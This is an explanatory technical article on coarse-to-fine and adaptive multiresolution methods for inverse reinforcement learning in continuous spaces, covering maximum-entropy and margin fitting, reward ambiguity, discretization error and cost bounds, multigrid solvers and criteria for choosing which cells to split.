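# Coarse-to-fine and adaptive multiresolution methods for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces

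## What the method is for and how the procedure runs

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a number that scores each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The reward is easy to write for chess, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but hard to write for scrambling an egg. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes the egg example from earlier work on training machines with human feedback. A person can still demonstrate the task on camera, and IRL tries to recover the reward from the recording.

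Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that used inverse reinforcement learning to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, improving route quality by 16–24%. A road network has a finite number of segments, but in a continuous space, such as a floor or the joint angles of an arm, the unknown reward has a value at each of infinitely many points, and the recordings cover few of them. Coarse-to-fine methods first fit a reward with one value for each of a few large regions, then split regions where fitting the recordings requires more detail. Adaptive methods split unevenly, so a busy doorway may end up with forty small regions and an empty corner with one.

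### The decision problem and its inverse

Nearly all of this work rests on the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) for the next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly at random. Its value function is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each starting point:

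V(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

For the best policy, V satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ].

Solving this equation for a known reward is the forward problem.

In a simple example, a robot has to cross a room six metres by four, from one door to the other. Its state is its position on the floor. Each action moves it about ten centimetres in some direction, with a little wheel slip, so a straight crossing takes around sixty steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward at the far door is multiplied by 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, when valued from the start. A puddle half a metre wide lies near the middle of the floor. A person steers the robot across ten times by remote control, and each time the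 path bends round the puddle.

The inverse problem is to find a reward that explains those ten paths. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it as finding the reward that best explains a set of demonstrated trajectories, given an MDP without its reward. A sensible answer for the room would be a small penalty per step and a large penalty in the puddle. The two standard ways of fitting a reward define "best explains" differently.

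### Two ways to fit a reward

Both usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) does: r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_Kφ_K(s). A feature, or basis function, can be any function of the state. The simplest choice for a continuous space comes from a partition, which divides the space into regions called cells, with φ_k equal to 1 inside cell k and 0 elsewhere. Then w_k is the reward of cell k, and the value of a policy is the sum, over cells, of w_k times the expected discounted number of steps the policy spends there. These expected totals are called feature expectations. A fitting method that relies on them cannot detect anything else about what happens inside a cell, and refinement later has to correct this.

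The older way is to demand that the expert's actions be optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began from the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The derivation is short, and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Seoul National University, goes through it. Suppose the reward depends on the state alone. Then the robot collects r(s) whatever it does next, r(s) drops out of the comparison between actions, and the expert's action a₁ is optimal exactly when

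Σ p(s′|s,a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every state s and every other action a,

where V is the value function of the expert's own policy. Because V is a linear function of the unknown rewards once the policy is fixed, these are linear inequalities.

The inequalities have a whole region of solutions, so margin methods choose one under which the expert clearly outperforms other policies. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives an iterative version that keeps a list of rival policies. Each iteration finds weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert outperforms every rival by the largest possible margin t. It then solves the forward problem for those weights and adds the resulting policy to the list. The procedure repeats until t is negligible. A later variant, maximum margin planning, requires a wider margin against rivals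 that behave more differently from the expert. It also allows violations with a penalty, so that one poor demonstration does not ruin the fit.

Even so, a margin is an awkward thing to ask of people. As Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out, the method has serious trouble when no single reward makes the demonstrations both optimal and much better than the alternatives, and with imperfect demonstrators that happens often. Their alternative treats the expert as noisily optimal. Among all probability distributions over paths whose average feature counts match those of the demonstrations, they chose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that adds no further preference between paths. In a deterministic world it has the form

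P(ζ|θ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where ζ is a path, f(ζ) its feature counts, θ the reward weights (the w of the margin methods), and Z(θ) the sum of the numerator over all paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path e (about 2.7) times as likely. Fitting θ means maximising the probability of the demonstrated paths, and the gradient is pleasantly plain: demonstrated feature counts minus the counts that the current model predicts. If the driver averaged three steps in some cell and the model predicts seven, the reward of that cell goes down.

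The algorithm computes the predicted counts in two sweeps. The first works backward from the end states, summing the exponentiated rewards of all paths onward from each state. Ratios of these sums give the action probabilities. The second works forward from the starting position, using those probabilities to add up the expected visits to each state. Every update of θ requires both sweeps.

When actions have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the formula by the transition probabilities along the path, an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Rawat and Rust note that the original entropy also counts randomness in the environment and so favours risk. The later "causal" version counts only the agent's own randomness and leads to a softened Bellman equation:

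π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), with Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) and V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a).

Economists had already reached the same choice probabilities from a different premise, that people choose optimally but for reasons an observer only partly sees.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2008 method on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On 7,403 held-out trips, its most likely route shared 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The gain is real but not enormous. The test used a discrete road network with 22 hand-chosen features, so it supports the likelihood but doesn't show how to divide up a continuous space.

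If no demonstration enters a cell, its demonstrated count is zero, so the likelihood's gradient with respect to that cell's reward is negative however low the reward already is, and fitting drives the reward towards minus infinity. This hardly matters with a few large cells, but with thousands of small ones, most of the floor is unvisited. The usual remedy is to penalise large weights, which Ziebart and colleagues justify as the right response to uncertain feature counts. They also note that the error bound on those counts grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so adding many cells loosens it only slightly.

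### Many rewards fit one behaviour

If every reward in the room is zero, all paths earn the same, so the careful bend round the puddle is optimal, and so is driving in circles. The all-zero reward therefore satisfies all the inequalities above. The maximum-entropy likelihood rules it out, because a zero reward makes all paths equally likely, which would fit best only if the driver had wandered at random.

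Other ambiguities survive both methods. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that one can take any function h of the state, called a potential, and add γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ without changing which policy is optimal. The reason is a telescoping sum. Over a long path the additions come to

[γh(s₁) − h(s₀)] + γ[γh(s₂) − h(s₁)] + … = −h(s₀),

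and −h(s₀) is the same whatever the robot does. They also proved a converse: apart from positive rescaling, any other change can spoil the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the MDP. In the room, let h be minus the distance to the far door. The altered reward pays the robot for every step of progress and charges it for every retreat, all over the floor, and the best route stays where it was.

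This ambiguity can cause unnecessary refinement. A reward with only two values, one for wet and one for dry, might explain the robot's behaviour, but so might an equivalent reward that varies everywhere. A method that can choose either could keep splitting cells to represent the second. Giving each cell a single reward, whatever move the robot makes, rules out most of the additions that produce such equivalent rewards, because they depend on where the robot goes next. Some ambiguity remains, since doubling every reward doesn't change how a perfectly optimal expert behaves.

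Rawat and Rust give an extreme example in which the reward of each action is log π(a|s), the logarithm of how often the expert takes action a in state s. This reward reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly but contains no other information. If a sofa is then moved across a robot's usual route, the transitions change, and rewards that explained the same behaviour in the old room can send the robot different ways round. More data from the old room cannot determine which reward is right. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, though seeing the agent under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can help. For continuous spaces, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse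 reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, at first assume that the expert's entire policy is known, and likewise characterise a set of cost functions that would explain it.

### Why a continuous space is hard

The obvious way to represent the room is with a grid. Ten-centimetre squares give 60 × 40 = 2,400 states, which a modern computer handles easily. But a real robot also has a heading, and dividing that into 36 values raises the count to 86,400. Adding ten levels each of forward speed and turning speed raises it to 8.64 million. In general, a grid with N points along each of d dimensions has N^d states. Richard Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality.

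Computation grows faster than the number of states. According to Rawat and Rust, one sweep of the simplest solver takes on the order of |A||S|² operations for |S| states and |A| actions, and one step of policy iteration, which needs fewer steps, takes on the order of |S|³. Adding the heading multiplies the number of states by 36, and therefore the work in a policy-iteration step by 36³, or roughly 47,000, unless the solver can exploit sparse transitions. It could do so in a room, where the robot only reaches neighbouring squares. IRL repeats this computation for each reward update, so a fit that takes 200 updates solves the forward problem 200 times.

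Coarse-to-fine refinement is one of several responses to the curse of dimensionality, and it is not the most popular. Large-scale IRL now mostly uses neural networks for the reward and runs the inner solver for only a few iterations per update. Rawat and Rust point out that nobody has proved that neural networks break the curse, however well they do in practice. Econometricians use a different shortcut when the reward is linear in K known features. They estimate the expert's policy directly from the data and solve K + 1 linear systems once, before searching over weights. This shortcut suits partitions well because the features of a cell's two halves sum to the feature of the original cell, so splitting it requires only one more solve. The state space must still be small enough to enumerate.

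### The refinement loop

Methods differ in nearly every detail, but the procedure has a common outline. In the room it would run like this.

1. Choose a coarse representation. One-metre cells give 24 unknown rewards. How coarse one can safely start depends on how error and cost change with cell size.
2. Fit those rewards by a margin or likelihood method, solving the forward problem as often as the method requires.
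3. Score the regions with a split criterion, a number that ranks cells by how much they seem to need more detail. The obvious score, demonstrated visits minus predicted visits, fails here: a converged maximum-entropy fit without a penalty has driven that difference to zero in every cell. The score has to look inside. In the cell with the puddle, the driver's steps all skirt one edge while the model spreads its steps across the water.
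4. Refine the cells with the highest scores. Quartering the puddle's cell lets the wet quarter take a reward of its own. With smooth basis functions, this step adds a narrower one or moves an existing one.
5. Refit from the previous solution. Give each new cell its parent's reward, and the refined model starts out exactly as good as the old one. In deterministic MDPs the maximum-entropy fit is a convex problem, so this head start saves time without changing the answer. Where the problem is not convex, the starting point can decide which answer comes out.
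6. Stop when further splits no longer help on demonstrations kept out of the fit. The fit to the training demonstrations is useless as a stopping signal, since after a split it can only improve or stay level.
7. Test the result, preferably somewhere new. A reward that predicts held-out paths in the same room may still fail once the sofa moves.

### What a method may refine

Papers use "refinement" and "multiresolution" for four different operations, and it is easy to credit one with the benefits of another.

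Refining the reward lets it take more values. Step 5 guarantees only that the fit to the training data will not get worse. Refining the reward does not make the forward problem easier to solve. A planner may well need all 2,400 squares to steer around a puddle even when the reward has only 24 values, so a coarse reward reduces the data needed but leaves most of the computation to be done.

Refining the value function makes the solver more accurate for a given reward, but even an exact value function does not correct a wrong reward. Rawat and Rust show that the largest error in V is at most the largest violation of the Bellman equation divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the error can therefore be up to 100 times the violation, so a small violation does not guarantee a small error.

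Refining the dynamics model changes its predicted transitions. Suppose the model records only which one-metre cell a robot is in, and the robot takes ten steps to cross a cell. Because the model doesn't track position within the cell, it has to assign about a one-in-ten chance of leaving at every step. Its predicted crossing times therefore vary much more than the real ones, which are nearly constant. The fitting procedure then adjusts the reward to account for this discrepancy, as if it reflected a preference. Rawat and Rust warn of a related danger, that inaccurate dynamics models estimated from limited data can compound errors in the recovered reward.

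The last operation divides the demonstrations instead of the space. If two people drove the robot and one of them did not mind the puddle, a single reward will not describe either driver, however small its cells. Sorting the ten paths into two groups, each with its own reward, solves this problem. Any guarantee is about whether the paths are sorted correctly, and it depends on statistical assumptions about how the groups arise.

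The four main families of methods mix these operations. Tree methods divide the space with a sequence of yes-or-no questions and give each final region a reward. Some of this work fits preference labels, which are a person's choices between pairs of recorded behaviours, instead of demonstrations. Basis-adaptation methods keep a small set of smooth functions and shift or reshape them to suit the demonstrations. They rely on linearly solvable MDPs, a special class in which a change of variable makes the Bellman equation linear. Diffusion wavelets are basis functions at several scales, built from the dynamics, and researchers first developed them for value functions. Nonparametric models infer the number of components from the data, and a component may be a reward feature or a group of demonstrations. No one has compared all four families on a shared benchmark, and their published scores cannot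 be used to rank them because each family was tested on its own tasks with its own measures.

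## Choosing the first resolution: error and computing cost

All four families have to start from some resolution, which determines the minimum error of the first fit and largely determines how much computation that fit takes. For a partition into cells, estimating either quantity takes little more than basic algebra.

### From a continuous space to a finite one

The usual discretization cuts each coordinate of the state into equal intervals, which gives square or cubic cells with one reward value each. Another option is to pick a sample of states, perhaps from the demonstrations, and assign each point to the nearest sampled state. The cells are then small where the data are dense, but their shapes are irregular and some cells elsewhere are very large.

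The finite model also requires the probability of moving from each cell to every other cell under each action. One can estimate these probabilities with a simulator by applying the action many times from the cell and counting where the agent lands. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Dong and Wang, 2024) ran 1,000 such trials for every cell and action. If there is a formula for the probability density of the next state, one can instead evaluate it at the grid points and rescale the results to sum to one, as *An Optimal Multigrid Algorithm for Continuous State Discrete Time Stochastic Control* (Chow and Tsitsiklis, 1988) did.

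Merging states can leave a sequence of cells that is not Markov, as with the robot that takes ten steps to cross a one-metre cell. This problem worsens as cells get wider relative to the distance covered in one step. In work on learning algorithms for continuous control, Pareigis described the relation between time step and cell size as crucial whenever a grid is refined. The time step also adds its own error. Pham, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Discretization Error from Regularized Reinforcement Learning to Continuous-Time Stochastic Control*, proved that for policies with a fixed degree of randomness, this error is nearly proportional to the step length, with a constant that grows as the policies become less random.

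### The loss from a coarse reward

Suppose the state space is the unit square and the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, measured in the maximum norm (the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps). If we divide the square into cells of side h and give each cell the true reward at its midpoint, the error is at most h/2, because no point in a cell is further than that from the midpoint. Going from an 8 by 8 grid to a 64 by 64 grid reduces the worst-case error from 1/16 to 1/128 but increases the number of cells from 64 to 4,096.

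Refining only ten of the 64 coarse cells to side 1/64 splits each of them into 64 small cells. The mixed grid then has 54 + 640 = 694 cells, about a sixth as many as the uniform fine grid, and is just as accurate inside the ten refined cells.

A reward error matters because of the behaviour it produces. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the coarse one, which differs from r by at most e. Let π* be the best policy for r, and π̂ the best policy for r̂, found by a planner that knows the dynamics exactly. If V_r(π) is the expected discounted total of r under policy π, the loss from planning with r̂ is V_r(π*) − V_r(π̂), which researchers call the expected value difference.

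1. The two rewards differ by at most e at each step, so for any single policy the totals differ by at most e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ).
2. Hence V_r(π*) ≤ V_r̂(π*) + e/(1 − γ).
3. Since π̂ is best for r̂, V_r̂(π*) ≤ V_r̂(π̂).
4. By step 1 again, V_r̂(π̂) ≤ V_r(π̂) + e/(1 − γ).

Chaining the inequalities gives

loss ≤ 2e/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor of 0.95, the divisor is 0.05, so the bound is 2.5 for the 8 by 8 grid and about 0.31 for the 64 by 64 grid. For comparison, the values of any two policies differ by at most 20, because this reward varies by at most 1 over the square.

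The bound is close to tight. In one example, an agent can jump to any point in one coarse cell but cannot leave it, and the reward rises steadily from the cell's left edge to its right. The coarse reward is constant across the cell, so a planner using it may keep the agent at the left edge. The agent then loses 1/8 on every step after the first, for a total of 2.375.

Since e = h/2, the bound is h/(1 − γ), so the tolerable loss determines the cell width. Raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the required cells a fifth as wide, which multiplies their number by 25 in two dimensions and by 15,625 in six.

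This calculation understates the error in IRL because it assumes the true midpoint values are known. IRL has to estimate them, and an estimate can be wrong by far more than h/2, especially in cells that no demonstration enters. Smaller cells can remove only the h/2 part of the error.

Sharp edges in the reward also limit the worst-case bound. The reward jumps at the edge of a puddle, and a cell that straddles a jump of size J has an error of at least J/2 however small the cell is, so the bound eventually stops improving as the cells shrink. But halving the width of the straddling cells doubles their number and quarters the area of each, so the badly fitted area still halves. A bound can reflect this improvement only if it accounts for how much time the agent spends in those cells.

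### Weighting the error by where the policies go

Let μ_π(k) be the expected discounted number of steps that policy π spends in cell k. Over all cells these numbers add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 20 here. Let e_k be the worst reward error in cell k, and write the true reward as r = r̂ + d, where d is the error at each point. The loss then splits into two parts:

loss = [V_r̂(π*) − V_r̂(π̂)] + [V_d(π*) − V_d(π̂)].

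The first bracket is never positive, because π̂ is best for r̂. In the second, d is at most e_k in size throughout cell k, so

loss ≤ Σ_k e_k · (μ_π*(k) + μ_π̂(k)).

Kamoutsi and colleagues use the same split in one of their proofs, with costs in place of rewards. Setting every e_k equal to e recovers 2e/(1 − γ).

Let q* and q̂ be the shares of discounted time that π* and π̂ spend in the 54 coarse cells of the 694-cell grid. The bound is then about 0.31 + 1.09(q* + q̂). If both policies stay inside the refined cells, the bound is about 0.31, the same as for the uniform fine grid, which has six times as many cells. If each policy spends a tenth of its discounted time in the coarse cells, the bound rises to about 0.53.

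The main risk comes from q̂. Demonstrations tell us about q* because the expert produced them, but π̂ is whatever policy scores best on the fitted reward. If the fit overvalues a coarse cell, the planner will send the agent there. If the agent can reach a single coarse cell immediately and stay in it, q̂ can be close to 1 while q* is still zero, which raises the bound to 1.41. If both policies can settle in coarse cells, the bound returns to 2.5. A guarantee for every starting point is therefore limited by the size of the largest cell the agent can reach.

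q̂ is easy to check. Once the planner has found π̂, a forward sweep through the model gives the time π̂ spends in each cell. If much of that time falls in coarse cells, those cells need splitting, even if the expert never visited them.

### What the computation costs

The computing time for an IRL fit is roughly the number of reward updates times the number of planning sweeps per update times the time per sweep, plus the overhead of refinement. A sweep of value iteration applies the Bellman equation once to every cell. This multiplies the largest error in the value function by at most γ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, a value function that starts at zero can be wrong by as much as 20, and 135 sweeps are enough to reduce that error to 0.02.

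With four actions, N cells as the states and the |A||S|² cost per sweep given earlier, the three grids compare as follows.

| Grid | Cells | Loss bound | Operations per sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 | 64 | 2.5 | 16,384 |
| 8 by 8, ten cells refined | 694 | 0.31 if both policies stay in refined cells, otherwise up to 2.5 | 1.9 million |
| 64 by 64 | 4,096 | 0.31 | 67 million |

With 200 reward updates of 135 sweeps each, the uniform fine grid takes 1.8 trillion operations and the mixed grid takes 52 billion, about 35 times fewer. When each action leads to only a few nearby cells, the number of operations grows with N instead of N², and the mixed grid takes only about six times fewer.

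The table's loss bounds assume an exact planner, but its operation counts assume that the planner works on the reward's own cells. These assumptions are compatible only if coarsening the dynamics adds negligible error, and the error can be large. For a problem whose dynamics and costs are both put on a grid, *One-Way Multigrid Algorithms and Their Optimality for a Class of Fixed-Point Problems* (Chow and Tsitsiklis) cites a bound on the value error of Bh/(1 − γ)², where B depends on the problem's smoothness and dimension. At γ = 0.95, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 400, compared with a factor of 20 when only the reward is coarsened. A designer may therefore combine a coarse reward with a fine planning grid, in which case every sweep takes 67 million operations regardless of the number of reward cells.

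Refinement overhead depends on the order of the splits. If the method quarters all ten cells at once and repeats this on the resulting cells twice more, the grid grows from 64 cells to 94, 214 and 694. With the same number of updates at each stage, the whole sequence takes 12% more computation than the last stage alone if computation per update grows with the square of the number of cells, N, or 54% more if it grows with N. If the method instead splits the ten cells one at a time, each straight down to the finest size, and refits after every split, it needs eleven fits on grids that total 4,169 cells. When computation grows with N, this is slightly more than fitting the uniform 4,096-cell grid once. Splitting in batches is worth the loss of precision about which cell to split next.

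Each split also forces new transition estimates, both for the new cells and for every cell from which the agent can reach them.

Warm starts have the opposite effect, because starting from the previous value function reduces the sweeps needed after each reward update. If an update changes no reward by more than 0.01, the correct value function moves by at most 0.2. The previous value function was accurate to 0.02, so its error is now at most 0.22, and 47 sweeps bring it back within tolerance, compared with 135 without the warm start. Smaller updates need fewer sweeps each, but the fit then needs more updates.

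### One-way multigrid for the forward problem

The best theory of coarse starts is for planning with a known reward. In the one-way multigrid method, the solver iterates on a coarse grid until its remaining error is about as large as the error due to the grid itself. Further iterations would be wasted, since even the exact solution on that grid has about that much error. The solver then halves the cell width, gives each new cell its parent's value, and continues on the finer grid. It never returns to a coarser one.

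Chow and Tsitsiklis call this rule folk knowledge and show why it works. Let D be the bound on the grid error at the new level. Grid error is proportional to cell width, so the bound was 2D at the previous level, where cells were twice as wide. The inherited answer is within 2D of the old grid's exact solution, which is within 2D of the true solution. The true solution is within D of the new grid's exact solution, so the new level starts with an error of at most 5D and has to reduce it to D. At γ = 0.95, this takes 32 sweeps per level, however fine the final grid is. If a solver works only on the finest grid, the number of sweeps it needs grows with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

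The coarse levels add little computation. In the unit square with a fixed list of actions, doubling the cell width reduces the computation per sweep to a sixteenth, so all the coarser levels together add less than 7% to the computation at the finest level.

What multigrid saves, then, is a logarithmic factor, and the curse of dimensionality stays. For n state dimensions, m action dimensions and a permitted error ε, the total work is of order

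(1/(1 − γ)) · [1/((1 − γ)²ε)]^(2n+m).

In the square, with m = 0, halving ε still multiplies the work by 16.

Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, proved that no algorithm can improve on this exponent in the worst case. They used an adversary argument. If an algorithm evaluates the transition density at too few points, many small cells remain unexamined. The adversary raises the density slightly in some of these cells and lowers it in others, which changes none of the values the algorithm has evaluated but shifts the true answer by more than 2ε. The algorithm must return the same output for both problems, so its error exceeds ε on at least one of them.

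The result covers adaptive algorithms, which choose each look-up based on earlier ones. In their one-dimensional paper, Chow and Tsitsiklis conclude that adaptation does not help for this class of problems. This weakens the case for adaptive grids, but less than it first appears. The theorem concerns the hardest problem in a broad class and requires accuracy at every state. An adaptive IRL method can be accurate only where the two policies go, and it helps on rewards with large flat areas, which are not the hardest case.

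An IRL method can use one-way multigrid unchanged as its inner solver. The theorem does not extend to fitting the reward, because it requires an update that converges to a single solution at a known rate and coarse solutions that approach the true one at a known rate. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, so the reward fitted on a coarse grid need not be close to the one fitted on a fine grid. The grid error bound also assumes a known limit on how fast the cost function varies, but in IRL that function is unknown. A finite set of demonstrations leaves a sampling error that no grid can remove. Stopping the coarse fit early is still sensible, though no proof supports it.

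### An experiment with three fixed grids

There is little direct evidence on grid size in IRL. Dong and Wang tested a method that searches for a reward under which some policy close to the observed one is optimal. The state space was the unit square, and γ was 0.9. Each action moved the agent 0.2 in one of four directions, with random noise of up to 0.1 in each coordinate. The true reward was 1 in the top right corner, from 0.8 to 1 on both axes, and 0 elsewhere. The observed policy had a wrong action in some states, called "noisy" states. The error is the average absolute difference between the true and recovered rewards.

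| Grid | Basis functions | Error, no noisy states | Error, four noisy states | Share of states that are noisy, at four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 25 | 0.1563 | 0.1571 | 4% |
| 20 by 20 | 100 | 0.0955 | 0.1383 | 1% |
| 30 by 30 | 225 | 0.0799 | 0.1074 | 0.4% |

Finer grids did better in every column. Dong and Wang attribute this mainly to a lower relative noise level, which confounds the comparison. Four wrong states are 4% of the coarse grid but 0.4% of the fine one, so the fine grid had an easier problem. A fair comparison would corrupt the same share of the square on every grid.

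Dilution can't fully explain the drop in error, because the error also halves without noise. Two other changes may also have contributed: the finer grid had nine times as many smooth basis functions for representing the reward, and its simulated transitions followed the real motion more closely. The smaller cells can't have helped by resolving the reward better. The corner's boundary at 0.8 falls exactly on a cell edge in all three grids, so even the coarsest could represent the true reward perfectly with one value per cell.

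The size of the errors is also less reassuring than their trend. The rewarded corner covers 4% of the square, so a recovered reward of zero everywhere would have an error of 0.04, half the lowest error in the table. Dong and Wang report that the recovered rewards have the right shape, which would make them far more useful than a reward of zero. The experiment gives little help in choosing a first resolution.

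### Guarantees for bases fixed in advance

Some of the strongest theorems for IRL in continuous spaces are for methods without refinement, where the basis functions are chosen before any demonstrations are collected. The theorems establish how well a reward built from those functions can perform. An adaptive method should perform better with the same number of basis functions.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (Dexter, Bello and Honorio, 2021) assumes a one-dimensional state, a finite set of actions and a fully known expert policy. The method expands the transition densities in orthonormal functions, such as suitably scaled sines and cosines, and keeps the first k. Each orthonormal function has unit size and no overlap with the others, so the algorithm can estimate each coefficient by averaging over sampled transitions. It then places checkpoints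 so that every state is within a distance c of one, and solves a linear programme for the k reward weights that requires the expert's action to beat every alternative by a fixed margin at every checkpoint. With other quantities fixed, about k² log k sampled transitions suffice.

The checkpoints lead to an explicit rule for choosing the resolution. Let β be the smallest advantage of the expert's action under the best suitably scaled reward, and let ρ be the fastest rate at which such an advantage can change with the state. The theorem requires c < β/ρ, so that the advantage cannot fall to zero between checkpoints and checking the checkpoints is enough. A designer rarely knows β or ρ, but the rule still shows that the spacing should depend on how narrowly the expert's action beats the alternatives, as well as on how smooth the reward is.

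When the linear programme succeeds, the expert's policy is strictly optimal for the recovered reward, though that reward may not be the true one. The theorem requires the absolute coefficients in each row of the transition matrix to sum to less than 1/(2γ), where γ is the discount factor. If the basis contains the constant function, as Legendre polynomials do, one row always sums to at least 1 because probabilities integrate to one, so the theorem covers only γ < 1/2. Dexter and colleagues ran one of their tests at γ = 0.7, outside that range, and the predicted relation between sample size and failure rate still held. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions unless the dynamics split into independent low-dimensional parts.

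Kamoutsi and colleagues allow several dimensions and continuous actions. They write both the unknown cost c and a stand-in u for the value function as weighted sums of fixed basis functions, then look for the smallest ε that satisfies two conditions. One requires that at every state x and action a,

c(x,a) + γ E[u(x′)] − u(x) ≥ −ε.

The other constraint requires the discounted total of the left-hand side along the expert's path to be at most ε. Together, the two mean that no action may look much better than u predicts, and the expert's actions must look about as good as any. A further constraint rules out constant costs, which would explain any behaviour.

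Both unknowns enter linearly, so a single convex programme finds them together without solving the forward problem. Some basis-adaptation methods also avoid solving it, as do methods that recover rewards through classification and regression. The first condition still has to hold at infinitely many points. Kamoutsi and colleagues impose it at a random sample of these points and give a probabilistic bound on the error from leaving out the rest.

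Under the full set of constraints, the expert is within ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) of optimal for the recovered cost, or 21ε at γ = 0.95. The smallest achievable ε is at most a constant times the sum of two distances, from the true cost and from the true value function to the nearest functions the basis can represent. A basis that fits the cost well can therefore still fail because it fits the value function badly. The distances also include differences in slope, and the theory assumes basis functions without jumps. The theorem therefore does not cover a basis with one constant value per cell, and a designer who wants its guarantee has to use overlapping, sloping functions instead.

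### Coarse-to-fine choice of actions

A continuous action space also multiplies the computation needed for planning, and coarse-to-fine search over actions already works on robots. In *Continuous Control with Coarse-to-fine Reinforcement Learning*, Seo, Uruç and James (2024) train a network to choose each coordinate of an action in stages. For example, the range of a joint movement might start as −1 to 1. The procedure divides this range into B equal bins, picks the one with the highest estimated value, divides that bin into B again, and after L levels uses the midpoint of the last bin. This takes B × L evaluations per coordinate, while a single grid of the same precision would need B^L. For simulated manipulation, they used five bins and three levels, which takes 15 evaluations instead of 125. Starting from 100 demonstrations per task, the method consistently outperformed their standard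 reinforcement-learning baselines across 20 tasks.

This could serve as the forward solver inside an IRL loop when the actions are continuous. It refines only the actions, so the resolution of the reward must be chosen separately. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) points out that errors compound across levels and the search cannot correct an early mistake. If the best action lies in a bin whose other actions are poor, the first level may discard the whole bin. This matters more in IRL than in ordinary control because the planner then predicts behaviour that the current reward does not favour, and the next update distorts the reward to compensate.

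## Deciding which regions to refine

Properly testing every possible next split in a grid of 64 cells would take 64 new fits. Refinement methods therefore rank cells with a score that takes less computation, called the split criterion. Most published criteria come from planning and ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent knows the reward or observes it as it goes. *Adaptive Partitioning and Learning for Stochastic Control of Diffusion Processes* (2025) traces the early ones to two ideas, splitting where the agent goes often or splitting where the value function fits badly. Demonstrations make two more scores possible, which are the last two in the table.

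| Criterion | Score for a cell | Needs | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitation count | Number of demonstrated steps in the cell | Demonstrations only | Places the expert avoided |
| Value variation | Average gap between the values at the cell's corners | A reward and a solved forward problem | Whether the variation affects any decision |
| Action disagreement | 1 if the best action differs between corners, otherwise 0 | A reward and a solved forward problem | Errors elsewhere that misplace the boundary |
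| Held-out gain | Rise in the log-likelihood of held-out demonstrations after the split | A refit for each candidate | Rewards that no demonstration tests |
| Expected information gain | Expected drop in uncertainty about the reward from one more demonstration | A probability distribution over rewards | Rewards that the distribution rules out |

### Visit counts

Nouri and Littman, in *Multi-resolution Exploration in Continuous Spaces*, keep a tree of cells and halve a cell once it holds more than ν sampled points, taking the axes in turn. They also compute how far the agent should trust its model in each cell:

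knownness = min(1, (count/ν) · (μ/size)).

Here μ is the cell width of a uniform grid suited to the total amount of data. It shrinks as data arrive, so a large cell that counted as well known early on no longer does later. Where knownness is low, the planner assumes the best possible reward, which leads the agent to explore there. Nouri and Littman tested this on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. The agent learned a very good policy slowly with a fine fixed grid, a worse policy quickly with a coarse one, and a good policy quickly with the variable grid.

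Bernstein and Shimkin (2009), in *Adaptive-Resolution Reinforcement Learning with Efficient Exploration in Deterministic Domains*, give the best argument for splitting cells by visit density. As the agent learns, it spends more of its time near the optimal path, which is where it needs high resolution. The argument looks even stronger for IRL, because competent demonstrators are near that path from the start. It also agrees with the visit-weighted loss bound, though for a smooth reward that bound makes visits times cell width a better score than visits alone, which would keep splitting cells that are already tiny.

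An explorer's visits are better evidence of a region's value than a demonstrator's. Bernstein and Shimkin's agent adds a bonus to each cell's reward in proportion to the cell's width, so a large cell looks attractive until the agent has visited it and found otherwise. Demonstrators already know the environment and never test the bad parts, so a low count in IRL may mean that a region is terrible, irrelevant, or just as good as the one they chose.

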